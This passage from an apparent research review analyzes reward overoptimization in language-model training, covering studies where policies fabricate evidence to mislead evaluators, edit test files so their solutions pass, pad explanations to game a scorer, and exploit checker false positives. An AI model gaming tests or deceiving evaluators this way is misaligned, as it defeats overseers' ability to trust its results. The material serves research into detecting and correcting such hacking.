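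In that task, QuALITY, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The gold reward came from an answer key that people had compiled by reading the passages without a time limit. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy against two reward models, one trained on human judgments of answers and arguments from this task and the other on general preferences between chat responses.

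The other task was APPS, with a 7-billion-parameter coding model as the policy. The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so it used a program to imitate human evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. This proxy therefore gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, defined as the two that the untrained policy's programs passed most often. The gold reward required passing every test.

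The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which policy had written each answer. They had three minutes for a QuALITY answer and ten for a program, and could write and run their own tests. The false-positive rate here is how often they approved a wrong answer, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Percent, before → after training | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS, two simplest tests |
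|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Evaluators' false-positive rate | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

True correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong about its QuALITY answers more than half the time.

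When Wen and colleagues trained the policies on the gold reward instead of the proxy, correctness improved and the policies misled evaluators far less often. The proxy reward is therefore a more likely cause of the flat correctness than a weak policy. *Reward Under Attack* did not include this comparison.

If Wen and colleagues had used human approval as the gold reward, all three runs would have looked successful. A learned gold model fitted to those approvals would probably have shown the same improvement. The answer key and the hidden tests let researchers measure the gap between data labels and what people actually want, a gap the 2022 experiment left out.

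The team surveyed evaluators' explanations to learn how the policies misled them. On QuALITY, the trained policy fabricated more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. On APPS, its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made errors harder to find by reading. Evaluators had to rely more on the three to five tests they wrote. The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all of them, while the untrained policy's typically failed the first. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

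The human results for code come from only ten students. Nine of them made more errors after training, but the p-value for the increase was 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each QuALITY setting.

### Why the two-test proxy is hard to exploit by sampling

The APPS result does not show overoptimization in the strict sense, because the paper compares only the start and end of training. Correctness may have risen and then fallen in between, or barely changed. The proxy's structure still gives some evidence of what training changed.

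For a given problem, let a be the share of the policy's programs that pass the two simplest tests, and q the share of those programs that pass all the others too. Correctness is then a·q. With best-of-n and a random pick among the programs that pass, it becomes

q · (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ).

The chance that the selected program is correct never falls as n grows. If a is 0.4 and q is 0.5, a single program is correct 20 percent of the time and the best of four is correct 44 percent of the time, with the rate approaching 50 percent for large n. A pass-or-fail proxy that accepts every correct program therefore can't make correctness rise and then fall under best-of-n.

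Reinforcement learning can change q, the share of test-passing programs that are correct. If training doubles the pass rate a from 0.4 to 0.8 while q drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the proxy reward doubles but correctness stays at 20 percent. Something like this probably happened on APPS, where the policy learned to write programs that pass simple tests without solving the problem. With this kind of proxy, reinforcement learning and best-of-n could therefore give completely different curves even when plotted against the proxy reward, unlike in the 2022 reward-model experiments.

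### A test file that the policy can edit

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses another programmatic proxy, with a more direct loophole. The task comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), whose proxy is also a program rather than a learned model. The policy must combine three or four numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It receives a blank solution file and a completed test file, and must return both, leaving the test file unchanged. The proxy runs the returned solution against the returned test file, while the gold reward runs it against the original test file.

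The policy, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, first learned from 15,000 demonstrations by OpenAI's o4-mini, a tenth of which showed tampering with the evaluation. When reinforcement learning used only the proxy reward, the policy stopped doing the arithmetic and altered the test file instead. Its average proxy reward exceeded its average gold reward by more than 96 percentage points.

This proxy fails differently from a learned scorer. A learned scorer's errors depend on its training data, so more data or a larger model may reduce them, and an exploit for one problem may not work on another. The test runner has no training data or model size, so the 2022 findings about those don't apply to it. It runs the files it receives correctly, but the policy edits the tests in them, and the same edit works on every problem. Running every solution against the original test file would remove the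 exploit.

Damani and colleagues tried KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and tampering stayed above 96 percent with all three. They suggest that a tampered response can share most of its tokens with an honest one and so stay close to the original policy.

The KL penalty was weak compared with the reward, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the initial policy solves a problem honestly one time in five and tampers one time in 100. The KL distance from the initial policy is log 5, or 1.6 nats, for a policy that always solves the problem honestly, and log 100, or 4.6 nats, for one that always tampers. With a weight of 0.01, the penalties differ by 0.03, while the reward for passing is 1. A much larger weight might have favored honest solutions, but it would also have slowed learning. Because the paper reports final tampering rates rather than gold reward against KL distance, it doesn't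 test whether a penalty is equivalent to early stopping.

Adding a learned model to the reward worked much better. Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator to estimate the probability that the returned files came from the demonstrations rather than the policy, and multiplied the proxy reward by that probability. Tampering fell to 1 percent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent, nearly as high as after training on the gold reward.

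The researchers kept updating the discriminator on the policy's latest responses. Tampering increased briefly around step 30, then fell to almost zero. The researchers suspect that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written the response. These updates resemble those in the Atari runs, but the discriminator needed labels only for the source of each response, not for its correctness. The discriminator could help because most demonstrations were honest.

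A separate experiment in the same paper shows the limits of such a proxy. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair buggy programs, using human-written repairs as demonstrations and unit tests to measure accuracy. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits like those of human programmers, but its repairs passed the tests no more often than before. Constant updates kept the discriminator current with the policy's style but gave it no direct information about which repairs worked.

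## Explanations of access rules judged by an exact checker

Unit tests and answer keys grade a model's result but not its reasons. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can grade the reasons exactly. The model explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request, such as an intern's attempt to email a file, and the program works out which facts about the request determined that decision. The researchers trained the model on seven flawed versions of this grade and measured the results with the exact version.

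### Finding the reasons that mattered

Each request has ten features, including the tool in use, the user's role, the login level and the destination. Each feature has a few possible values, which makes 124,416 possible requests. An access rule is a list of conditions, and the first condition that fits a request determines whether it is allowed or blocked. A program computes the decision for every possible request and stores the results in a table.

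A set of features is sufficient for a decision if the decision stays the same however the other features change. It is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any feature from it would make it insufficient.

An invented rule blocks a request if the user isn't logged in or if the request sends passwords to a public website, and allows everything else. An intern who isn't logged in tries to send passwords to a public website, and the rule blocks the attempt. This decision has two minimal sufficient reasons. One is the missing login, and the other is the combination of passwords and a public destination. Each guarantees a block whatever else changes. The missing login plus the user's role is sufficient but not minimal, because the missing login is enough by itself.

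The program finds these reasons by trying all 1,024 subsets of the ten features, smallest first. For each subset, it looks up whether every request with the same values for those features gets the same decision.

A second program picks out the features that an explanation cites by matching phrases. Let E be the set of cited features, R the set of features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and m any single minimal sufficient reason. Then

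precision = |E ∩ R| / |E|,

recall = the largest value of |E ∩ m| / |m| over all m,

reward = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) − penalties.

Precision is low if many cited features are irrelevant, and recall is low if the explanation is far from giving any complete reason. The penalties apply to explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision. In the invented case, citing only the missing login gets a reward of 1. Citing all ten features gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.3, for a reward of 0.46.

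This gold reward is exact only if the phrase matching is right. The researchers checked the matching with a language model rather than with people. Most of the flawed rewards rely on the same phrase matching, so a misread explanation could distort both the proxy and the gold reward.

### Seven flawed rewards

The policy was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that had already learned to write explanations by imitating another model's. In each training step, it wrote eight explanations of one decision, and the update favored those with above-average rewards, as in GRPO. A run had 150 steps, or 1,200 explanations. The researchers tested the policy on 96 requests under four access rules that it had not trained on. Before the first step, its true reward was 0.731, with a standard error of 0.020.

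The table gives the true reward after training, with two values where the researchers ran two seeds. A step provides no learning signal if all eight explanations get the same reward.

| Training reward | What it measures | Final true reward | Steps without signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Precision and recall | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | How nearly the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
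| Recall-only | Recall without precision | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | Exact formula, after randomly switching features between cited and not cited | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | The same | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% | The same | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse features | Exact formula, with related features treated as one | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
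| Outdated rule | Exact formula, with one condition missing from the access rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Learned judge | Exact formula, with a language model picking out the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |

Of the seven flawed rewards, only the judge, a Claude Haiku model, is learned. The other six are programs, so proxy size and training data don't affect them.

In one sufficiency run, the proxy reward on the test requests ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. Citing all ten features always earns a perfect sufficiency score, because fixing every feature fixes the decision. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other sufficiency run. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and received a proxy reward of 1.00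 and a true reward of 0.55. The explanations became slightly shorter on average, so a developer who monitored only their length would have missed the padding.

True reward fell by about 2.4 standard errors in the first run and 3.3 in the second, assuming the measurements before and after training are independent. The recall-only run ended with a proxy reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692. This true reward is clearly worse than the mean of 0.871 reached by training on the exact reward, but only about 1.5 standard errors below the starting point.

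In these runs, the proxy reward and the exact gold reward moved in opposite directions. The paper reports totals only for the start and end of training, so we can't tell whether the gold reward rose first. The cause differs from the extremal Goodhart effect, in which a proxy fails on unfamiliar responses, because the sufficiency score did not detect padding either before or after training, and the policy was already citing more features than it needed before training began.

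Random noise did about as much harm as padding in these runs. With 30 percent noise, the true reward ended at 0.641, almost the same as in the worse sufficiency run. But the noisy reward ended at only 0.46, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency score was nearly perfect.

The harm from noise also depended on the training method. Under an earlier recipe that didn't limit the size of each update, the true reward with 15 percent noise collapsed to 0.083. One run trained on the exact reward also dropped under that recipe, to 0.401, so noise was not the only cause.

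The outcome-only reward failed because almost every explanation stated the right decision. All eight therefore usually received the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps didn't change the policy. The true reward ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value.

The learned judge did no measurable harm, but it only had to identify the cited features. A program still supplied the minimal sufficient reasons and calculated the reward. There was also only one short run, and 1,200 explanations may be too few for training to expose the judge's weaknesses. VerifyRM, the reward model in *Cooper*, also had an easy task, yet training against it eventually caused a collapse.

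### Selection error and the sign of the gap

Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict the damage before training. For each of 60 requests, they used templates to write six kinds of text. Five cited either a complete reason, half of that reason, every feature, no features or only irrelevant features, and the sixth stated the wrong decision. They scored each text with the exact reward and with each flawed reward.

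Selection error is the share of pairs in which the flawed reward gives the higher score to the text with the lower exact reward. It covers only pairs whose exact rewards differ, and a tie in the flawed reward counts as half an error. The exact reward has a selection error of 0, and random choice has 0.5. The gap is the average flawed reward minus the average exact reward. A flawed reward is optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

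In the table, damage is the true reward after training on the exact reward minus the true reward after training on the flawed reward. The last column comes from a second implementation of the experiment with similar settings.

| Training reward | Selection error | Gap | Damage, original | Damage, second implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.027, 0.065 | 0.010, 0.019 |
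| Outdated rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | −0.003, 0.031 | −0.006, −0.013 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.051 | 0.024, 0.001 |
| Learned judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.006 | not run |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.193, 0.223 | 0.018, 0.012 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.179 | 0.122 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.204, 0.232 | 0.083, 0.093 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.230 | 0.071, 0.068 |
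| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.158 | 0.019, 0.094 |

In the original runs, selection error separated the harmful rewards from the nearly harmless ones. Every reward with a selection error of 0.09 or less caused damage of at most 0.065, and every reward with an error above 0.19 caused damage of at least 0.158.

The paper summarizes the original runs with the formula

damage ≈ β · s · u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps with a learning signal. The fitted β is 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The researchers conclude that optimistic rewards do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error that reaches the policy.

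This asymmetry depends on the factor u. In the original runs, 15 percent noise, which is pessimistic, had almost the same selection error as the optimistic recall-only and sufficiency rewards and did almost the same damage. The optimistic rewards look worse only because they did their damage in fewer effective steps. The second implementation supports the asymmetry better, because at nearly the same selection error, the two optimistic rewards did between 0.083 and 0.122 of damage, while 15 percent noise did less than 0.02.

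The researchers fitted the formula after the original runs, so only the second implementation tested its predictions. In that implementation's first set of runs, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 for the sufficiency reward and 0.389 for the outcome-only reward, but the observed values were 0.084 and 0.033.

The sign of the gap also depends on the texts being scored. The learned judge underestimated the true reward on the template texts but overestimated it on the policy's own explanations at the start of training, where it gave an average reward of 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731.

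Selection error can also miss a flaw that is rare in the test texts. In the earlier example with three types of math solution, the verifier's selection error is only 0.02, lower than any value in the table, yet a large search ruins accuracy. The check on access rules revealed the danger of padding because one of the six kinds of text was padded, but it would not reveal an exploit that nobody had thought to include.

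### What the second implementation confirmed

Ten more runs repeated the sufficiency experiment with other software, varying the base model, the amount of preparatory training, the number of trainable weights, the numerical precision and the seed. In every run, damage was positive and the policy cited more features than its exact-reward counterpart. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven runs. So the padding exploit does not depend on one particular setup.

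The size of the damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the ten runs, while the original average was 0.218. In the team's tests, neither the number of trainable weights nor the numerical precision explained the difference. Positive damage doesn't prove that the true reward fell during training, since a run can end with a lower true reward than its exact-reward counterpart but a higher one than it started with.

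With Phi-3.5-mini as the policy, more preparatory training raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. The researchers conclude that a policy must be competent enough before it can exploit the reward. But the two values differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, so this is weak evidence on whether more capable policies overoptimize more.

A test on real access rules showed that a reward can be computed exactly and still be a poor measure of a good explanation. Without further training, the policies explained decisions under five public access rules from cloud software. The padding policy, which cited nearly every feature, got the highest average reward, 0.779, while the two policies trained on the exact reward got 0.740 and 0.745. These differences are within the margin of error, but they show that the reward barely penalized padding. The real rules had only three to ten features each, and about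 70 percent of the features that the padding policy cited were relevant.

The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. No policy had more than about 4 billion parameters, and every run used essentially the same training recipe. The results give reward by training step rather than by KL distance, so they can't be used to test the 2022 formulas.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

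Other researchers have added errors to exact checkers for arithmetic, word problems and code. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo3 model with 7 billion on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20 to about 90 percent over 500 steps.

Moderate random errors and some systematic false negatives (correct answers that the checker always rejected) slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every response in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums. But a policy can't work around a checker that rejects every answer to a certain type of problem, so it learns nothing from those problems.

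Systematic false positives did more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were only close, nearly every response passed by about step 50, and accuracy leveled off too low. Accuracy also leveled off when the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly." When the accepted word was "python," accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy had started writing Python-like code that it couldn't run and making up the output.

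To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues compared the accuracy of responses containing a given phrase with that of other responses to the same problem. Rewarding a common phrase tended to cause a collapse if responses containing it were less accurate than average, and a plateau if they were more accurate. A phrase that was rare and associated with wrong answers usually did no harm, because the policy used it less and less.

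The initial error rate did not predict how well training went. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers than the checker that allowed near misses on both sides, but training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

This is a problem for selection error as a predictor. For a pass-or-fail checker, comparing a random correct response with a random wrong one gives

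selection error = (false-positive rate + false-negative rate) / 2.

The one-sided checker therefore has a lower selection error than the two-sided one at the start of training. It is also less optimistic, because it accepts fewer wrong answers. It scores better on both measures even though it led to the worse result. Arunkumar and colleagues present their method as an answer to the finding that error rates don't predict outcomes, but it would have failed on this example.

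Egashira and colleagues also used the correct checker for some training steps. Using it once every ten steps mostly prevented a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The policy usually kept producing the accepted word but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### False positives and false negatives

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that false negatives do more damage than false positives. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Their workshop paper covers 108 settings per model, with one seed per setting.

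Random errors leave little reason to expect a difference. If the checker rejects correct answers with probability p and accepts wrong ones with probability x, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − p and a wrong one earns x. The advantage of being correct is therefore

1 − p − x,

so both kinds of error reduce it equally. Because the flips are random, the policy can't learn to trigger or avoid them.

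The study's fitted equations don't support its conclusion either. For the larger model, they predict that 30 percent false positives alone would raise final accuracy by 8.5 points and 30 percent false negatives alone by 7.8. For the smaller model, they predict a loss of 6.1 points from false positives and 2.1 from false negatives, so false positives do more harm, the opposite of what the study claims. The predicted gains may result from fitting a smooth quadratic surface to data that drop steeply when both error rates are high.

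Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems with unit tests. In their main experiment, each error reversed the results for all the programs in a group. At a 20 percent error rate, the average test score was within 1 percentage point of the score without errors, though the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40 percent.

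The design explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage A. With error probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p) · A − p · A = (1 − 2p) · A,

which still points in the right direction if p is below one half. Errors that affected programs separately did somewhat more harm at a rate of 10 percent, although most of those settings had only one or two seeds.

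This design can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. When the researchers gave the two errors different rates, one random draw determined whether every pass in a group was flipped, and a second determined whether every failure was flipped. If only one flip occurs, all the rewards become equal and the group provides no signal. If both occur, the advantages reverse. As Plesner and colleagues point out, swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome.

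The noise results for access rules are less contradictory than they first appear. Switching each of ten features with a probability of 15 percent changes at least one feature in 80 percent of explanations, so this "15 percent noise" is a much larger disturbance than getting 15 percent of verdicts wrong. The damage also varied widely between the two implementations.

Across these studies, the more important distinction is whether a policy can control the error. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic false positive, as it did with padding and the word "python," and it can often learn to avoid a systematic false negative. Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to prefer a pessimistic reward if they must choose. The arithmetic results support this advice for errors that depend on the form of a response, but the GSM8K results give no good reason to extend it to random errors.

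Plesner and colleagues also ran a test closer to the 2022 experiment. They replaced the unit tests in training with a learned judge, which read each program and its tests and predicted which tests would pass. The gold reward came from running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the average test score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869.

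This fits the 2022 findings that the gold reward rises and then falls and that larger proxies help. But each judge had only one run, and the final test score covers only 90 problems. The judges scored training problems while the executed tests scored different ones, so the difference in problems could explain part of the gap between proxy and gold reward.

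## When the programmatic verdict is itself wrong

A program can run its check correctly and still misjudge a response. The check may cover only part of what people wanted, or it may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Because the program supplies the gold reward, these errors can make the gold curve fall when response quality hasn't, or hide a real decline.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

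A match with the answer key doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions that a rule-based checker had accepted. The solutions came from general Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The problems were 100 from MATH500, all 90 from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2024, and 100 from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. Annotators marked a solution as a false positive if it skipped an essential step, used invalid logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. They could ignore small slips that didn't affect the answer.

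One problem required the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The solution gave the sum as about 3.318 instead of 3.847 but still reached the correct answer, 3. Another solution listed seven steps with no calculation in any of them and ended with the correct number.

In these cases, the checker's verdicts were right if the gold reward is meant to check only the final number, but they were false positives if it is meant to measure mathematical reasoning.

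Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with both the checker and the annotators as the number of samples (n) grew. On AIME, a 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among up to 256 solutions per problem, which corresponds to a KL distance of up to 4.5 nats. Both measures generally rose with n, and a gap remained throughout. More sampling therefore didn't eliminate flawed reasoning, but accuracy as judged by the annotators showed no overall decline over this range. The evidence is coarse because the paper plots the gap without reporting its size, and with 90 problems the standard error of an accuracy can reach 5 percentage points.

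The share of accepted solutions with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty. On AIME, it was also higher for the general models than for the math models. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower share than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made unjustified assumptions.

The problem was worse for coverage, the share of problems with at least one accepted solution. Coverage was far higher than best-of-n accuracy when the checker graded the solutions, but much of that lead disappeared when people graded them. Wang and colleagues conclude that coverage overstates what even a perfect selector could achieve. Lucky solutions may also account for part of repeated sampling's lead over verifier-guided search in the earlier math experiments, because coverage there was also measured against an answer key.

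False positives can change which of two models ranks higher. With best-of-256 on the 90 AIME problems, a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers had 27 solutions accepted (30.0 percent), and a standard Qwen model of the same size had 25 (27.8 percent). The annotators found flawed reasoning in 7 of the first model's accepted solutions (25.9 percent) and 4 of the second's (16.0 percent), which leaves 20 and 21 sound solutions. These counts are too small to show that either model is better, or that training on final answers encourages flawed reasoning.

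### False positives on hard problems

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, explain why false positives concentrate on hard problems. Let a be the share of a model's solutions to a problem that are correct, and e the false-positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts every correct solution, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

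(1 − a)·e / (a + (1 − a)·e).

Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 1 percent of wrong ones. If the model succeeds half the time, about 1 percent of accepted solutions are wrong (0.005/0.505). If it succeeds 1 percent of the time, about 50 percent are wrong (0.0099/0.0199), and at a success rate of 0.1 percent, 91 percent are. The checker's error rate is the same in all three cases, but as correct solutions become rarer, wrong ones make up more of what it accepts.

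The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. A larger search raises the overall share of false positives because the additional problems for which it finds accepted solutions are mostly hard. For a problem that the model can never solve, the chance that at least one of n wrong solutions passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent at n = 100. If one passes, the problem counts as solved on a coverage curve.

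To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues sampled up to eight solutions per problem from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and graded them by answer matching. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematicians with doctorates reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models judged 1,000 accepted solutions from each group. The table gives the percentage that each reviewer considered false positives.

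| Reviewer | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, 32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

The rise from 28 to 49 percent is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the formula may not fully explain it either. The formula assumes the same false-positive rate for every problem, a simplification acknowledged in the paper, and a model may also guess more on harder problems. The groups also separate problems by difficulty only roughly, since a model that solves a problem half the time still has a 1 in 16 chance of failing four times in a row.

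In another experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the answers in the key with 0. Sampling found a solution that matched a false answer in 4.3 percent of cases with two samples per problem and in 28.1 percent with 16. Yet after four rounds of training on the accepted solutions, the model trained with 16 samples was more accurate, at 19.1 percent compared with 12.7 percent. Taking 16 samples had also produced about four times as many training pairs, which apparently outweighed the extra false positives.

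### Correct answers that a checker rejects

Checkers also reject correct answers. The rule-based checker in the *Cooper* experiments was Math-Verify, an open-source program that extracts a final answer and compares it with the key. Hong and colleagues report that it judged 79.93 percent of responses correctly on the math part of VerifyBench, a test for answer checkers. In counts they also report, Math-Verify rejected 204 of 549 correct responses (37 percent) but accepted only 15 of 549 wrong ones (2.7 percent). They attribute the false negatives to answers in formats that its rules couldn't parse.

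False negatives strengthen the hard-problem effect because they remove correct solutions from the accepted set. At Math-Verify's two error rates, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises from 4 percent when a model succeeds half the time to 81 percent when it succeeds 1 percent of the time. The error rates come from the benchmark's varied responses, so the checker should reject fewer correct answers from a model that reliably uses the expected format.

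Test suites can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 500-task benchmark that served as the gold reward for the software-agent verifiers. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the set. At least 59.4 percent of these, about 82 tasks or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

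If no solution could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent. Top scores had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, so little room would have been left. But a patch may still pass an overly strict test by matching a detail the test requires, and a model that has seen the published solution is more likely to supply that detail. OpenAI's other objection, that benchmark tasks and their solutions have entered models' training data, is therefore more serious. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also rates the benchmark as flawed.

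The audit doesn't show how often the tests accept broken patches, because OpenAI looked at tasks that models usually failed, and false positives would appear mainly on tasks that models usually passed. This selection also means that the 59.4 percent figure can't be extended to the rest of the benchmark.

### A check that covers part of the task

Instruction checkers can be accurate about everything they check and still leave most of the task unchecked. IFBench adds a constraint to an ordinary request, and a program checks only whether the response meets the constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the response had to include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. Three language-model judges rated it 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared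 with 9.33 for the same model's answer to the request without the constraint.

Training on such a checker made the omission worse. Across five model settings with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. On prompts where a model went from failing the check to passing it, quality dropped by 2.05 points on average.

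In this experiment, the program is the proxy and a learned judge supplies the gold reward, whereas most experiments with programmatic ground truth do the reverse. The quality scores therefore have the weaknesses of a learned gold model. Even without a judge, though, it is clear that a response of five digits doesn't answer a request for an explanation.

Yoon and colleagues' remedy uses the original policy to estimate how probable each response would be if the request had no constraint. A response gets a small bonus if it is at least as probable as the policy's original answer to the constrained request, but no more probable than its answer to the plain request. Above the upper limit, the response gets nothing. The limit is necessary because rewarding probability without one had taught the policy to repeat phrases. With this remedy, quality averaged 4.59 and the constraint score 34.64, so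 the models kept their quality but made less than half the gain in constraint satisfaction.

### What checker errors do to an overoptimization curve

Suppose that at a given n, the checker accepts a share s of the correct responses that the proxy selects and a share e of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is A, the measured accuracy is

M = s·A + e·(1 − A) = e + (s − e)·A.

If s and e are the same at every n, and s is larger than e, the measured curve stays between e and s and peaks at the same n as the true curve. Every true gain or loss is multiplied by s − e. If the true gain follows either of the 2022 formulas, both coefficients are also multiplied by s − e, so their ratio and the KL distance of the peak don't change.

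Compression can still make a decline hard to detect. With Math-Verify's error rates, s − e is 0.60, so a fall in true accuracy from 80 to 70 percent would look like a fall from 51 to 45 percent. Detecting it would take almost four times as many problems as with an error-free checker, at the same confidence.

The error rates may also change with n, because optimization changes which responses reach the checker. A rising false-positive rate can hide a decline in true accuracy. Suppose the checker accepts every correct response, and true accuracy falls from 30 to 20 percent while the false-positive rate rises from 2 to 14 percent. Measured accuracy then stays at about 31 percent. To hide a fall from 80 to 70 percent, the false-positive rate would have to rise from 2 to about 35 percent, because there are fewer wrong responses to accept.

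A rising false-negative rate can lower measured accuracy even when true accuracy hasn't changed. If true accuracy stays at 80 percent and the checker goes from rejecting 2 percent of correct responses to rejecting 15 percent, measured accuracy drops from 78 to 68 percent. This may explain part of the decline on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, since the checker apparently rejected correct answers that lacked the required hash signs. Conversely, a policy trained with reinforcement learning can appear to get better at math when it has learned only the expected format.

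Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found a related effect in coding in 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. With flawed verifiers, true accuracy fell as the search grew, because the share of false positives increased. A curve based only on the flawed verdicts would not have shown this fall.

### Shared and unshared errors

If a learned gold model shares the proxy's errors, its false-positive rate rises as best-of-n selects more of the responses that both models score too highly. This may have happened with the step-scoring proxies in Kim and colleagues' comparison. An answer check's errors have no such built-in link to the proxy's, so more searching will select more wrong solutions but won't make each one more likely to pass.

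That independence disappears if the same checker labels the proxy's training data. Suppose a checker rejects correct answers written as fractions. A verifier trained on its verdicts learns to give fractions low scores, and when the same checker grades the verifier's choices, avoiding fractions raises the verifier's measured accuracy. Most of the math verifiers in the earlier experiments were trained on answer checks like the ones that later graded them, so they may have learned some of the checkers' errors. Independence also disappears when a policy trains directly on the checker's verdicts, as happened in the experiments with deliberately faulty arithmetic checkers.

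Researchers can at least read and repair a program. After correcting a parsing rule or an overly strict test, a team can regrade all its stored responses with little effort. Correcting a learned gold model usually requires new labels and more training, and the new model may have different errors that are just as hard to find.

### Measuring the checker's errors

An experimenter can find out whether the error rates change by auditing responses by hand at several values of n, including some well past the apparent peak. The audit should cover rejected responses as well as accepted ones. If p is the share of accepted responses that are really correct and f the share of rejected responses that are, the corrected accuracy is

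A = M·p + (1 − M)·f.

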